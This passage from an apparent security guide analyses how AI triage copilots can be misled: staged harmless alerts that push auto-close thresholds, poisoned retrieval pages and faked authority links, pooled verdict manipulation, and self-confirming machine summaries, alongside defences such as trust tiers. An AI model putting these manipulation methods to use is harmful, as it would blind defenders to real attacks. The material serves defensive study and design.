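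The new message matches the lesson. Microsoft's agent also inspects links, so it might still detect the fake page, but it treats lessons as supporting evidence, and this one supports dismissing the message. The lesson about the training vendor in Microsoft's earlier example has a similar gap, because its only exception is for malware and a fake login page can steal a password without malware.

The analyst's verdict was right, but it didn't justify the lesson that the sender was legitimate. A harmless page on Monday doesn't show who owns the domain or what the page will contain on Friday. Analysts should confirm a business reason for the messages, for example with the payroll provider, before teaching the agent that a sender is legitimate.

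Some systems might instead learn from the proportion of similar alerts that turned out to be benign. Suppose a copilot closes an alert automatically if at least 95% of earlier similar alerts were benign. Last quarter, the accounts department had 20 alerts about laptops contacting new domains, of which 18 were benign and two were attacks. The benign share is 90%, so the next alert goes to an analyst. An attacker then sends the department links to harmless pages on new domains, and the clicks trigger 20 more alerts. Analysts correctly close them all as benign. The benign share rises to 38 out of 40, or 95%, so the copilot closes the next alert, which comes from a real attack.

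If there were N earlier alerts, m of them attacks, and the system closes alerts at a benign share of q, the attacker needs to stage this many harmless events:

n = m / (1 − q) − N

Here that is 2 / 0.05 − 20 = 20. Raising the threshold to 99% increases the number to 180, but the copilot would then close fewer genuine false alarms. If the team has never seen an attack of this kind, m is zero and the attacker doesn't need to stage anything.

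The system can make the attack harder by counting all alerts about one domain as a single event. If all 20 staged alerts involved one domain, the benign share would rise to only 19 out of 21, or 90.5%. The attacker could register 20 domains instead, but a burst of harmless alerts involving new domains is unusual enough for a team to investigate.

The Microsoft post claims that the phishing agent becomes more accurate with every interaction. That is plausible when past corrections resemble future cases, but here the attacker chooses both the events that analysts correct and the cases that follow. There appears to be no published test of staged events against a commercial triage agent, so nobody outside the vendors knows how many it would take to mislead a real product.

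### Exclusions that nobody revisits

Security teams had a similar problem before copilots. When a detection rule raises too many false alarms, an engineer adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alarm. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) measured what happens to exclusions afterwards, using nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations copy.

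Of 8,234 revisions to what the rules match, 1,642 added exclusions and 304 removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the removals, 52% happened within six months, and removals became very rare after about two years.

The study's explanation, which was not tested directly, is that analysts usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider it. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering a particular attack technique as on rules with alternatives. Only 71 exclusions were on rules without alternatives, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

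The study also found that an attacker without administrator rights could satisfy about 64% of exclusions based on file paths just by choosing a suitable name for a program. One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used to manage the backup copies of files that ransomware often destroys. In October 2022, its maintainers excluded everything in the Program Files folders and left a comment asking users to replace this with the specific applications they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later. An attacker needs elevated rights to write to those folders, but any program they put there can avoid the rule.

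These figures show how long exclusions last, but not how many are mistakes, because the researchers couldn't see whether the excluded activity was benign. They detected exclusions with software, and one researcher checked 58 of the detected cases by hand and confirmed 48 (83%). The true number of additions is therefore probably nearer 1,360 than 1,642. SigmaHQ also serves many organisations, so a single SOC might review its exclusions more or less often.

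Lessons that lead a copilot to close alerts could also persist, because fewer alerts of that kind then reach an analyst. They may accumulate faster than rules, because an analyst can add a lesson by writing a sentence.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a May survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), found no formal, auditable way to turn analysts' decisions into changes to detection rules while guarding against the spread of suppressions and against blind spots that attackers control. Microsoft's feedback page partly meets this need by showing who added each lesson, but administrators can't see there which real attacks a lesson might hide. Evidence from working SOCs is also thin, since only nine of the survey's 87 core studies tested systems on real SOC alerts or in operational use.

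### Mistakes that spread between customers

If a vendor learns from all its customers together, one customer's mistake can affect the others. Ndichu and colleagues describe a model that learns to treat a certain machine as benign because it is the company's own scanner. In a pooled system, the same kind of scanning could then look harmless at another company where an intruder is doing it, even if nobody has attacked the model itself.

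Antivirus companies have long relied on one another's verdicts. In an experiment published in early 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, marked ten of them as malicious in its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies flagged the ten files. Kaspersky acknowledged that overly cautious detection methods probably explained some of the results. Even so, if an analyst saw 15 engines agree, most of those verdicts could have been copies of one company's decision.

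In August 2015, Reuters reported allegations from two former Kaspersky employees that the company had exploited this copying to harm rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said staff had added malicious code to common legitimate files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal. Competitors that flagged the altered file might also flag the genuine one and disable it on customers' computers. Kaspersky denied running any such campaign and said it had been a victim of similar manipulation.

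A Microsoft manager separately told Reuters that the company had quarantined a harmless printer file in 2013 because of a doctored copy, and had later found thousands of altered files. His account supports the claim that someone was manipulating antivirus verdicts, but not the claim that Kaspersky was responsible.

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020) followed the verdicts of 65 VirusTotal engines on more than 14,000 files for a year. Some groups of engines agreed so closely that the researchers advised against treating them as independent. These engines may copy one another, or their companies may license the same engine. Either way, a copilot should count such a group as one source.

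Spammers have also tried to manipulate pooled feedback. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in 2018 that some spammers regularly marked large numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to confuse Gmail's filter. Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Gmail learns from an enormous number of users, but a security vendor may receive only a few verdicts on a new domain, so a much smaller number of false reports could change how the domain is classified.

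An attacker can also try to make a filter block legitimate messages. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A security copilot works differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small share of bad feedback has only a small effect.

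### What vendors disclose about sharing

Microsoft doesn't specify in its instructions for the triage agent whether a lesson stays within the customer's tenant, its separate share of the service. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation for Security Copilot, data sharing is on by default and a Copilot owner can turn it off. One setting lets Microsoft use captured data to build security models that may also serve its other products. The shared data can include users' prompts, the information the copilot retrieved and its responses. Microsoft doesn't mention lessons by name in the documentation, but its definition of customer data is broad enough to include them.

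Microsoft promises in another document that it does not use customer data to train the Azure OpenAI foundation models. That protects the general-purpose models but does not address what Microsoft's own security models learn. Turning sharing off stops new data from reaching Microsoft. For data already shared, the privacy page gives a deletion limit of 30 days in one place and 180 days in another. Deleting the data would not undo what a model had already learned from it.

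This is evidence that one customer's data could influence a model that others use, but not that individual verdicts pass directly between customers. The customer should ask for a contract that states whether the vendor uses one customer's verdicts, explanations or lessons for others, whether turning off sharing applies to all three, and whether the vendor can remove one customer's contribution after a compromise.

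### Limiting a lesson

Each lesson should apply only to what the analyst confirmed. For example, "The payroll provider confirmed on 5 October that it sends payslip notices from this address" is safer than "payslip notices are legitimate". An attacker can gain control of even a confirmed address, so the copilot should still check links and attachments.

Every lesson also needs an expiry date. A team could start with 90 days for a confirmed supplier and 14 days for a temporary event, such as a software rollout. The copilot should stop applying an expired lesson until someone confirms it again. This will bring back some false alarms, but it forces a review, which *The Exclusion Ratchet* found was rare. If the product has no expiry setting, the team can keep its own list of dates and ask an administrator to reject lessons as they expire.

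A second person should approve any lesson that makes the copilot more likely to close an alert. Lessons that raise severity can take effect with one approval, since their main drawback is extra work. A second approver helps against stolen accounts and careless corrections, but not necessarily against staged events, because both people may see the same harmless page. The approver should therefore ask for evidence of the business reason. If the product doesn't support approval, a Security Administrator can review new lessons each day.

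Analysts should also keep reviewing some of the alerts that lessons or rules suppress. Suppose a lesson closes 200 alerts a month and the team reviews a random 5%, or ten alerts. If one of the 200 is a real attack, the team has a 5% chance of seeing it. If the attack produces five of the alerts, the chance of seeing at least one of them is about 23%. Reviewing 20%, or 40 alerts, raises that to about two in three.

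Random sampling is therefore better at exposing a lesson that repeatedly hides attacks than at stopping the first attack. The team should add to the sample every closed alert that involves a new domain, account or program, since the lesson may never have covered such a case. The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the lesson. Microsoft's phishing agent does not classify alerts that suppression rules have already handled, so those need their own sample.

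### Limiting one customer's influence

Vendors that pool verdicts can also limit each customer's influence on the result. Suppose 30 customers have each given one verdict on a domain, 20 malicious and ten benign. An attacker then uses a compromised customer account to submit 1,000 benign verdicts. The table shows the benign share under different rules and numbers of compromised customers.

| Rule and situation | Calculation | Benign share |
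|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Every verdict counts, one compromised customer | 1,010 of 1,030 | 98% |
| One vote per customer, one compromised customer | 11 of 31 | 35% |
| One vote per customer, five compromised customers | 15 of 35 | 43% |
| One vote per customer, 170 compromised customers | 180 of 200 | 90% |

The cap works well against a single account, but only if enough customers vote. If only the compromised customer has seen a new domain, the benign share is 100% even with one vote each. The vendor can prevent this by requiring verdicts from, for example, 20 established customers before clearing anything, which limits each customer's share to 5%. A nine-day-old domain would rarely have that many verdicts, so it would usually stay "unknown". The vendor should also exclude trial accounts and count companies under common ownership once, because an attacker could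 otherwise add voters easily.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods for limiting hostile participants, but Ndichu and colleagues found no core study that applied shared learning across organisations to SOC alerts. They recommend building networks of 10 to 20 organisations, which participants would first need to test against a compromised member.

Pooling verdicts can be worth the risk because it provides earlier warnings. Suppose an attacker uses one domain against ten customers, and each has a 20% chance of recognising the attack on the first day. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one recognises it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. With pooling, the others could get a warning that day. The benefit disappears if the attacker uses a different domain for each customer.

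The same arithmetic applies to compromised accounts. If each of 500 customers has a 1% chance each year of losing control of an analyst's account, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A vendor with many customers should assume that some of its feedback comes from attackers.

Pooling verdicts is most useful for spreading warnings and most dangerous when it spreads decisions that something is safe. It is therefore reasonable to share warnings quickly but keep benign verdicts within the organisation that made them, unless many independent customers agree. Shared warnings should start an investigation rather than block a domain automatically, since the antivirus cases show how easily a false detection can spread. For the laptop, one credible warning from another customer would be enough to keep the alert open, but another customer's benign verdict would not be enough to close it.

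## Grading sources and setting trust tiers

A security team can have its copilot give outside warnings more weight than outside reassurance in everything it reads, not just in verdicts from other customers. To apply this rule, the team first has to decide how much to trust each source. Intelligence services have graded their sources in a standard way since the 1940s, and researchers have tested how well analysts use the grades.

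### A letter for the source and a number for the information

Analysts using the Admiralty code give each item a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. British Naval Intelligence devised the system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
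| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The grades F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, and neither is the worst grade. An unknown blogger's claim about the laptop's domain would be F6.

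Analysts are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. Separate grades suit the altered threat report described earlier, where the letter applies to whoever published that copy and each claim needs its own number.

### How analysts use the grades

In practice, raters tend to choose a number that matches the letter. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) cites a US Army field exercise in which matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of all ratings, with B2 alone making up 74%. If nearly every B source gets a 2, the number adds almost no information.

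Samet analyzed answers from 37 army captains finishing an intelligence course, after excluding 12 others whose answers were incoherent. When the captains saw only one of the two grades and had to guess the other, 27 expected it to match. The other ten treated the grades as independent, as the army's manual required.

The captains also estimated how likely a reported attack was, given the report's grades. Their estimates averaged 96% for A1, 75% for E1 and 38% for A5. Lowering the information grade by one step had about the same effect as lowering the source grade by two. Individual estimates varied widely, from 40% to 80% for a "fairly reliable" source, but the captains largely agreed on how to rank the 25 combinations from most to least likely.

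In a newer study, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 people from outside intelligence work to rate such codes. The two grades mostly counted about equally when participants rated how accurate the information was, but the source grade usually counted for more when they rated how trustworthy it was. Labelling a claim "trusted" on a copilot's screen may therefore draw attention to the publisher instead of the evidence.

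Participants in both studies rated codes attached to little or no real content, so analysts may behave differently with a full report. The results still suggest two precautions. A reviewer could grade the claims before seeing the publisher's name, although neither study tested this. A team should also attach a fixed action to each grade instead of a probability, because people agree much more on the order of the grades than on what each one means.

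### What happens to grades in shared data

In MISP, the sharing platform described earlier, users can attach the letter and the number to an entry as separate tags. STIX 2.1 has a single optional confidence field that runs from 0 to 100. dogesec's *Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability*, a post from a developer of threat-intelligence tools, gives the usual conversion. The numbers 1 to 5 become 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and a 6 leaves the field blank.

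This scheme drops the letter, so A1 and E1 both become 90. While the standard was under discussion, Dave Cridland argued that the code doesn't map to a single score, in a thread that Keirstead (2016) continued. The intelligence platform OpenCTI stores the letter in its own custom field, which other software may ignore. dogesec proposes two standard labels that any STIX system could read, one for the letter and one for the number.

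Converting a numeric score back into a label is also risky. If one tool stores "high confidence" as 100, another may display it as "confirmed by other sources" even if no other source has confirmed it. Kelley's 2017 proposal for the confidence field defined confidence as the producer's confidence in its own data. An attacker who shares an entry can therefore give it any score, so a copilot should not use that score to decide how far to trust the entry.

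OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) warns that some basic objects are not tied to a particular author, so filtering by author may let in invalid ones. The importing software should therefore record the team's own grade for the feed when each entry arrives.

CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) keeps the two judgements apart. The publisher supplies the confidence score, and the recipient attaches a separate opinion, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". CISA's software reaches its opinion in four steps and deliberately ignores the submitter's reputation:

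1. If the indicator is on a list of known-good values, a "malicious" label is improbable and a "benign" label is confirmed.
2. If the organisation has observed the indicator itself, a "malicious" label is confirmed and a "benign" label is improbable.
3. If an analyst has verified the indicator, the label is probably true.
4. If another source confirms it, the label is possibly true. Otherwise it is doubtful.

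Under these steps, an outside source's "benign" label can't outweigh the organisation's own detections. Agreement from another source also counts for less than it would under the Admiralty code, which is sensible when feeds copy one another.

A team should change steps 2 and 4 before adopting the procedure. CISA justifies step 2 by saying that people don't usually write detection signatures for harmless indicators. That makes sense for detections, but applied to ordinary traffic logs, the step would confirm the laptop's domain as malicious merely because the laptop had contacted it. Step 4 has no equivalent of the Admiralty grade 6, so a genuine indicator that nobody else has reported yet is scored 30, or doubtful, and a filter set at 50 would discard it.

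### Scoring documents by what others build on them

Grading thousands of documents by hand is impractical. *RAGRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating a source's authority from the rest of the collection. The method adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. The researchers, at the University of Texas at Austin, later renamed the method AuthRank.

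Threat reports often don't cite one another, so AuthRank infers the links. For each pair of documents on similar subjects, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the earlier one. The software then draws a link of that weight from the later document to the earlier one. Each document i gets a basic score a(i):

a(i) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ [w(j, i) / W(j)] × a(j)

n is the number of documents, w(j, i) is the weight of the link from document j to document i, and W(j) is the total weight of all links from j. The sum covers every document j that links to i. With β set to 0.85, each document starts with an equal share of 0.15 and receives 85% of what the documents linking to it pass on.

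Once a document passes a set age, the software lowers its score by one percentage point for each further month. It then adds the author's credibility, which is the average score of that author's documents. The researchers write that they average the credibility of co-authors, but their printed formula sums it, which would let an attacker raise a document's score by listing more names. The software then rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

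Suppose the collection holds four documents related to the laptop's alert. A is a security company's 22-month-old report on malicious browser extensions. B is another company's analysis, which continues A. C is the first company's new update, based 60% on B and 40% on A. D is a page by an unknown author that repeats some facts from A and calls the laptop's domain safe.

Each document starts with a score of 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375, and C and D stay there because nothing links to them. B also receives 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.0375 from C, for a total of 0.057. A receives 0.85 × (0.057 + 0.4 × 0.0375 + 0.0375) from the other three, for a total of 0.130. If scores start to fall after 12 months, A keeps 90% of its score. The first company's credibility is then the average of the scores for A and C, or 0.077.

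| Document | Basic score | After ageing | Author's credibility | Final authority | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.130 | 0.117 | 0.077 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.077 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

AuthRank gives the model k documents by fetching the 2k most similar to the question and keeping the k with the highest authority. With k = 2, it fetches all four documents and keeps A and C. An ordinary search would have kept C and D, including the false claim. Fetching by similarity first prevents a famous document on another subject from displacing relevant ones.

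### What the tests found

Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a large question-answering dataset, using the poisoned version from *PoisonedRAG* with one to five planted texts per question. They told the model to favour documents with high authority. Accuracy improved by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset lacks dates and authors, so the test covered only the links, without the adjustments for date and author.

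They also built a collection of about 300 excerpts from threat reports, news and Wikipedia, and asked the model five questions about known hacking groups. For each question, they planted ten passages supporting a false answer, for example that the Russian group Cozy Bear is Chinese. The model answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which the search returned only planted passages, the best of which scored 0.22.

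The researchers acknowledge that five questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The model may also have known from training that Cozy Bear is Russian. In three of the four correct answers, the top source was Wikipedia, with scores of 0.85 to 0.92. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a high score shows that other documents build on a page but not that the page is hard to tamper with.

In the most relevant test, which closely resembles the laptop case, the researchers wrote a blog post from a fictional security company about a domain that an attacker had prepared for later use. The post claimed that the domain delivered updates for a browser extension, that VirusTotal showed no detections, and that teams should suppress the alerts. Without AuthRank, the post ranked first and the model called the domain benign based on the post's claims. With AuthRank, a legitimate document with an authority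 score of 0.21 displaced the post, which scored 0.05, and the model answered that it didn't know.

That is the right answer, and it helps if the workflow keeps such alerts open. The test doesn't show how much of the change came from the ranking and how much from the instructions, because the model's explanation cited the rules on low authority.

### New reports and patient attackers

Document D in the example would get the same score if it were an honest researcher's first warning about the domain. Jia and colleagues call this a drawback, because first disclosures matter most in threat intelligence. They did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine ones. The credit for an author's earlier work helps established companies but not newcomers. A team should therefore send new reports from unknown authors to a separate review queue, so that reviewers see them even if they score low.

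The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't manipulate the authority scores. Suppose the attacker publishes three follow-up pages under different invented names, and the software links each of them only to D. In this small collection, D's final authority rises from 0 to 0.83, second only to A. If the new pages also name the domain, the search for the four most similar documents returns only the attacker's pages, leaving no legitimate document to rank. In a larger collection, widely used documents would score far higher than D, but few of them would mention a nine-day-old domain.

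An attacker could also publish under a respected author's name. Jia and colleagues suggest assigning authority first to a small set of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree. Agreement helps only if those authors are independent.

ClaimTrust also passes trust along links between documents, but it allows multiple links between the same two documents and links with negative weight. Jia and colleagues found that this design gave high authority to false claims that appeared among many true ones, and let attackers use negative links to lower the authority of honest documents. AuthRank reduces the first problem but doesn't solve it, because its model sometimes linked clean documents to malicious ones that contained correct facts.

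RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers, which works when the planted documents are a minority. TrustRAG looks for groups of planted texts with similar vectors. A single planted page about the laptop's domain could defeat both, because there would be no legitimate documents to outnumber it and no similar texts to group it with.

Jia and colleagues did not compare AuthRank with these methods, and they suggest using it alongside methods that examine the content. Newer tests of related defences, described earlier, are also a reason for caution because planted documents still got through both Ceraku's ranking and the cross-checking defence of Yu and colleagues.

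Teams could ask a language model to grade sources. Meng and colleagues tested 15 models on this task, using a measure on which 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.91, but the seven models specialised in security scored only 0.54 to 0.74. Specialisation in security is therefore no reason to let a model assign grades unchecked.

### Tiers with fixed permissions

A score can help decide which documents the copilot reads first, but an attacker may be able to raise it. What the copilot may use a source for should depend mainly on who can write to that source, which the team knows from its inventory of sources. A trust tier is a class of sources with a fixed rule on what the copilot may use their content for. The tiers below are a proposal based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested them as a set.

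| Tier | Examples | What the content may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company records that outsiders and ordinary staff can't change | Sign-in records, the software inventory, the supplier list in the purchasing system | Close an alert or raise its severity |
| 2. Reviewed statements with a named owner | Runbooks with few editors, confirmed lessons, outside claims that a reviewer has checked | Help close an alert if a tier 1 record also supports closing it; raise severity |
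| 3. Established outside sources | Advisories on a vendor's own site, paid feeds, reports from known security companies | Raise severity |
| 4. Open or unreviewed sources | Most web pages, open feeds, user comments, repository descriptions, ordinary wiki pages, the copilot's own notes | Suggest a lookup, and keep the alert open until the copilot has done it |
| 5. Text from the party under suspicion | The reported e-mail, the unfamiliar domain's own website, the owner's name in its registration record | Nothing; the copilot examines the text but gives no weight to its claims |

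A source belongs in tier 4 if its writers are unknown or it is graded F, whatever its reputation. A poor record can lower any source's tier, but popularity or a high confidence score should never raise it.

Each field gets its own tier because one VirusTotal response can contain tier 3 engine verdicts and a stranger's tier 4 comment. Even company logs contain tier 5 text, such as a username an attacker typed into a login form. A summary gets the tier of its least trusted input. Otherwise, the copilot could raise a false page's tier by summarizing it.

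A claim moves to a higher tier only when somebody checks it. For example, a vendor's list of fixed versions starts in tier 3. Once a reviewer confirms it on the vendor's site, the copilot can combine it with the software inventory to close an alert about an old flaw. If the copilot can check a claim in its own logs, which Park and colleagues would call level 1, the verdict rests on the logs, whatever the claim's tier.

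### Raising suspicion but never lowering it

Under these tiers, outside content can raise an alert's severity but never lower it, so an attacker gains nothing directly by publishing a page that calls the laptop's domain safe. A false warning can still waste an analyst's time, but it can't trigger an automatic block on a supplier.

The rule has to cover more than the final verdict. A false report that the extension only inserts advertisements leaves the alert open but weakens the response, because it shifts suspicion from an intruder toward a nuisance program. The copilot should therefore add an outside explanation to its list of possibilities without removing any others.

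The main drawback is more work for analysts. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a month, of which the copilot closes 800 and analysts review 200. If 120 of the closures rest mainly on outside content, the rule sends those 120 to analysts. If mistaken outside warnings reopen 5% of the other 680, analysts get another 34. They then review 354 alerts instead of 200, an increase of 77%. At ten minutes per alert, the extra reviews take about 26 hours a month.

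These numbers are invented, but a team can measure its own before enforcing the rule. For a month, the copilot can reach each verdict twice, with and without outside content, and record the cases where the verdict changes. Analysts can then check a sample of these cases to see how many the rule would have sent them needlessly.

The increase should shrink over time. If the 120 alerts concern the domains of only 30 suppliers, analysts can check them with 30 phone calls and add the confirmed domains to the supplier list, where they count as tier 1. Those entries need an expiry date, because a supplier can lose control of a domain.

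An attacker can exploit the rule by publishing many false warnings to exhaust the analysts, as the forged complaints against Tor did to hosting companies. The team can limit this by grouping warnings about one domain into a single case and letting tier 1 records settle it. Similarly, in CISA's first step, a known-good list outweighs a "malicious" label. The list should contain only specific services the team has verified, since attackers can also use large cloud providers.

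### Labels in the prompt and rules in code

A team could write the tier beside each passage in the prompt and tell the model to follow the table. The planted blog test suggests this can work, since the model gave little weight to documents marked as low authority. In the memory experiments, OpenClaw also stored few of the plain false facts it received, many of which arrived in blocks that its instructions labeled untrusted.

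Other results show why a label isn't enough to control whether a copilot closes an alert. The fake report in *ConfusedPilot* displaced the genuine one just by claiming precedence, and the models that Yu and colleagues tested sometimes endorsed claims even when they had noticed the contradictions. A model can also follow labels in ordinary cases and fail on the one alert an attacker has prepared for, so a high average test score doesn't guarantee that it will follow them during an attack.

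Code can enforce the rule by controlling what the model sees at each step. Give each verdict a number, with 0 for benign, 1 for needs review and 2 for malicious. The software first asks for a verdict based only on tiers 1 and 2 (T), then asks again in a new session with tier 3 added (U), and keeps the more serious answer:

final verdict = max(T, U)

If the model scores the laptop's alert 1 from the company's records, then 0 after a vendor's report leads it to treat the domain as safe, the result is max(1, 0) = 1, and the alert stays open. If it scores the alert 0 from the records, then 2 after reading a report that links the domain to an attack, the result is max(0, 2) = 2. The report can't lower the first score because the model gives that score before reading the report.

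Tier 4 pages go to a separate planning step, which can choose only from a fixed list of lookups. Lookup results from company records count as tier 1, but the page's own claims never reach the verdict step. If a lookup fails, the software should send the alert to an analyst.

The attacker can still influence which lookups the copilot chooses. A page might direct it to the extension's harmless update settings and away from the user's sign-in records. The software should run a minimum set of lookups for every alert of that type before it reads any outside page. For a new domain, these might cover the program that opened the connection, the programs that started afterwards, the supplier list and recent sign-ins.

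The extra verdict step adds cost and delay to each alert, so a team may reserve it for alerts that the copilot would otherwise close. To test the setup, the team can place a harmless false reassurance in one source from each of tiers 3 to 5 and run a full investigation. If the alert closes, the team should first look for a summary or stored note that carried the claim into a higher tier.

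## Keeping machine-written intelligence from confirming itself

A summary can carry a false claim into a higher tier, and it can also be mistaken for a second source. Suppose a language model summarises a threat report that contains an error, and someone publishes the summary or files it in a ticket. If another copilot later retrieves both, they agree, so the claim looks confirmed although nobody has checked it again. This can happen whether an attacker planted the claim or the first author made an honest mistake.

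### Two routes back to the copilot

A false claim can appear to be confirmed on the public web. An unknown attacker publishes a page claiming that the laptop's domain delivers payroll updates. A news site that uses a model to write daily digests repeats the claim, and a second site rewrites the digest. A copilot that searches for the domain then finds three pages making the claim, two of them derived from the attacker's.

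The other route stays inside the company. In October the copilot closes the laptop's alert and files a summary describing the traffic as payroll software updating itself, without noting that this explanation came from a stranger's web page. In November another laptop contacts the domain, and the copilot finds the October ticket, closes the new alert and files a second summary. By the fifth alert, four closed tickets give the same explanation, all based on that one page. The earlier rule, to reuse a closed ticket's checks but not its answer, prevents this only for tickets. The same text can return through monthly reports and shift hand-over notes, as it can through an agent's memory notes.

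The two routes can also combine. A company might share the domain with other organisations and attach its copilot's summary as a comment, which those organisations' copilots then treat as an outside opinion.

### A withdrawn figure about ransomware

A well-documented case of recirculation in security publishing began with a mistake by researchers. In a joint project of the business school MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) linked 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that use AI. Its executive summary made the stronger claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

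The paper's table undermines that claim. It lists attacks by eight groups, from 815 for LockBit to 74 for Funksec, and they total exactly 2,272. The researchers apparently counted every attack by a listed group, whether or not AI played any part in it. The evidence that the groups used AI was also thin. For four groups, which account for 1,707 of the attacks, the paper cites CISA advisories, but Gooding (2025) pointed out that none of them mention AI. For Akira, it cites a page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, although the paper says its incidents date from 2023 and 2024.

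Other publications repeated the figure, often in stronger words. On 11 September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks and assured readers that the statistic came from real-world data. Dataconomy's *MIT Sloan* (2025) also reported it, and Rosenquist (2025) recommended the paper in a blog post that another site republished. The claim also appeared in TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* and Cybersecurity News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*.

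Gooding described the dispute over the paper on 30 October, seven weeks after Sivesind's article. Techzine reports that specialists couldn't tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, as TechRadar describes in *Well, that is awkward*.

Nothing suggests that anyone planted the figure, and people may have written all the articles that repeated it, so the case is evidence of how a claim spreads but not of how much machines contribute. A copilot that counted documents would have found six in agreement, and might have added CISA as a seventh source if it also followed the paper's references. But all six documents had one origin, and withdrawing the paper didn't correct the other five. Corrections can spread in the same way. According to Techzine, Google's AI-written search summary also mentioned the lack of evidence for the percentage, presumably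 because critics had published their objections.

### Why a search may return the copy first

A copilot may see a report's summary but never the report itself. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had language models rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning. Human judges found the two versions equally relevant to nearly all the questions they checked. When a collection contained both versions, vector search tended to rank the rewrite higher, a pattern the researchers called source bias. The effect was stronger in rerankers, which many systems use to reorder the first results.

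Newer work by Xion and Nejdl (2026), *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, finds that the bias depends on how developers train the search model. They tested a model called Contriever on 300 questions. Before further training, it ranked the correct human passage first for 27.7% of questions and the machine rewrite of that passage first for 22.7%. After its developers trained it further on the MS MARCO dataset, it ranked the human passage first for 24.0% and the rewrite first for 31.0%.

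*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 search models on 14 collections. Five had learned mainly from questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant, and all five favoured machine-written text on every collection, although some of the differences could be chance. General-purpose models, which a company might well choose for its own documents, varied widely. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 collections, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12.

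Researchers disagree about why search models favour machine text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (*Perplexity Trap*, 2025) argue that search models overrate text that is easy for a language model to predict, as machine text usually is. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the search models themselves and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the training data, in which passages marked as relevant tend to read more smoothly than the rest. A search model trained on this data can learn to favour smooth writing, and therefore machine text.

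None of these tests used security documents, so a team should test its own search. It can take 50 threat reports and the copilot's summary of each, index both, and ask one question per report. If the summary ranks above the report in 32 or more cases, the search probably favours summaries, since a search with no preference would produce that result in only about one test in 30.

Accuracy figures may not reveal that machine-written articles have displaced original sources. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and added machine-written articles that combined those results. When these articles made up two-thirds of the collection, they filled about 80% of the top ten places with both keyword search and a language-model ranker. The share of correct answers stayed between 67% and 71% throughout. The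 machine-written articles were also correct more often than the original pages (67% against 52%), so banning them outright would remove useful sources.

Deliberately false articles did much worse in the same study. The language-model ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten, though keyword search gave them 19% of those places when they made up two-thirds of the collection. Every question also had ten ordinary web pages competing with the false articles, and a question about a nine-day-old domain would not have those.

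### A copilot that reads its own answers

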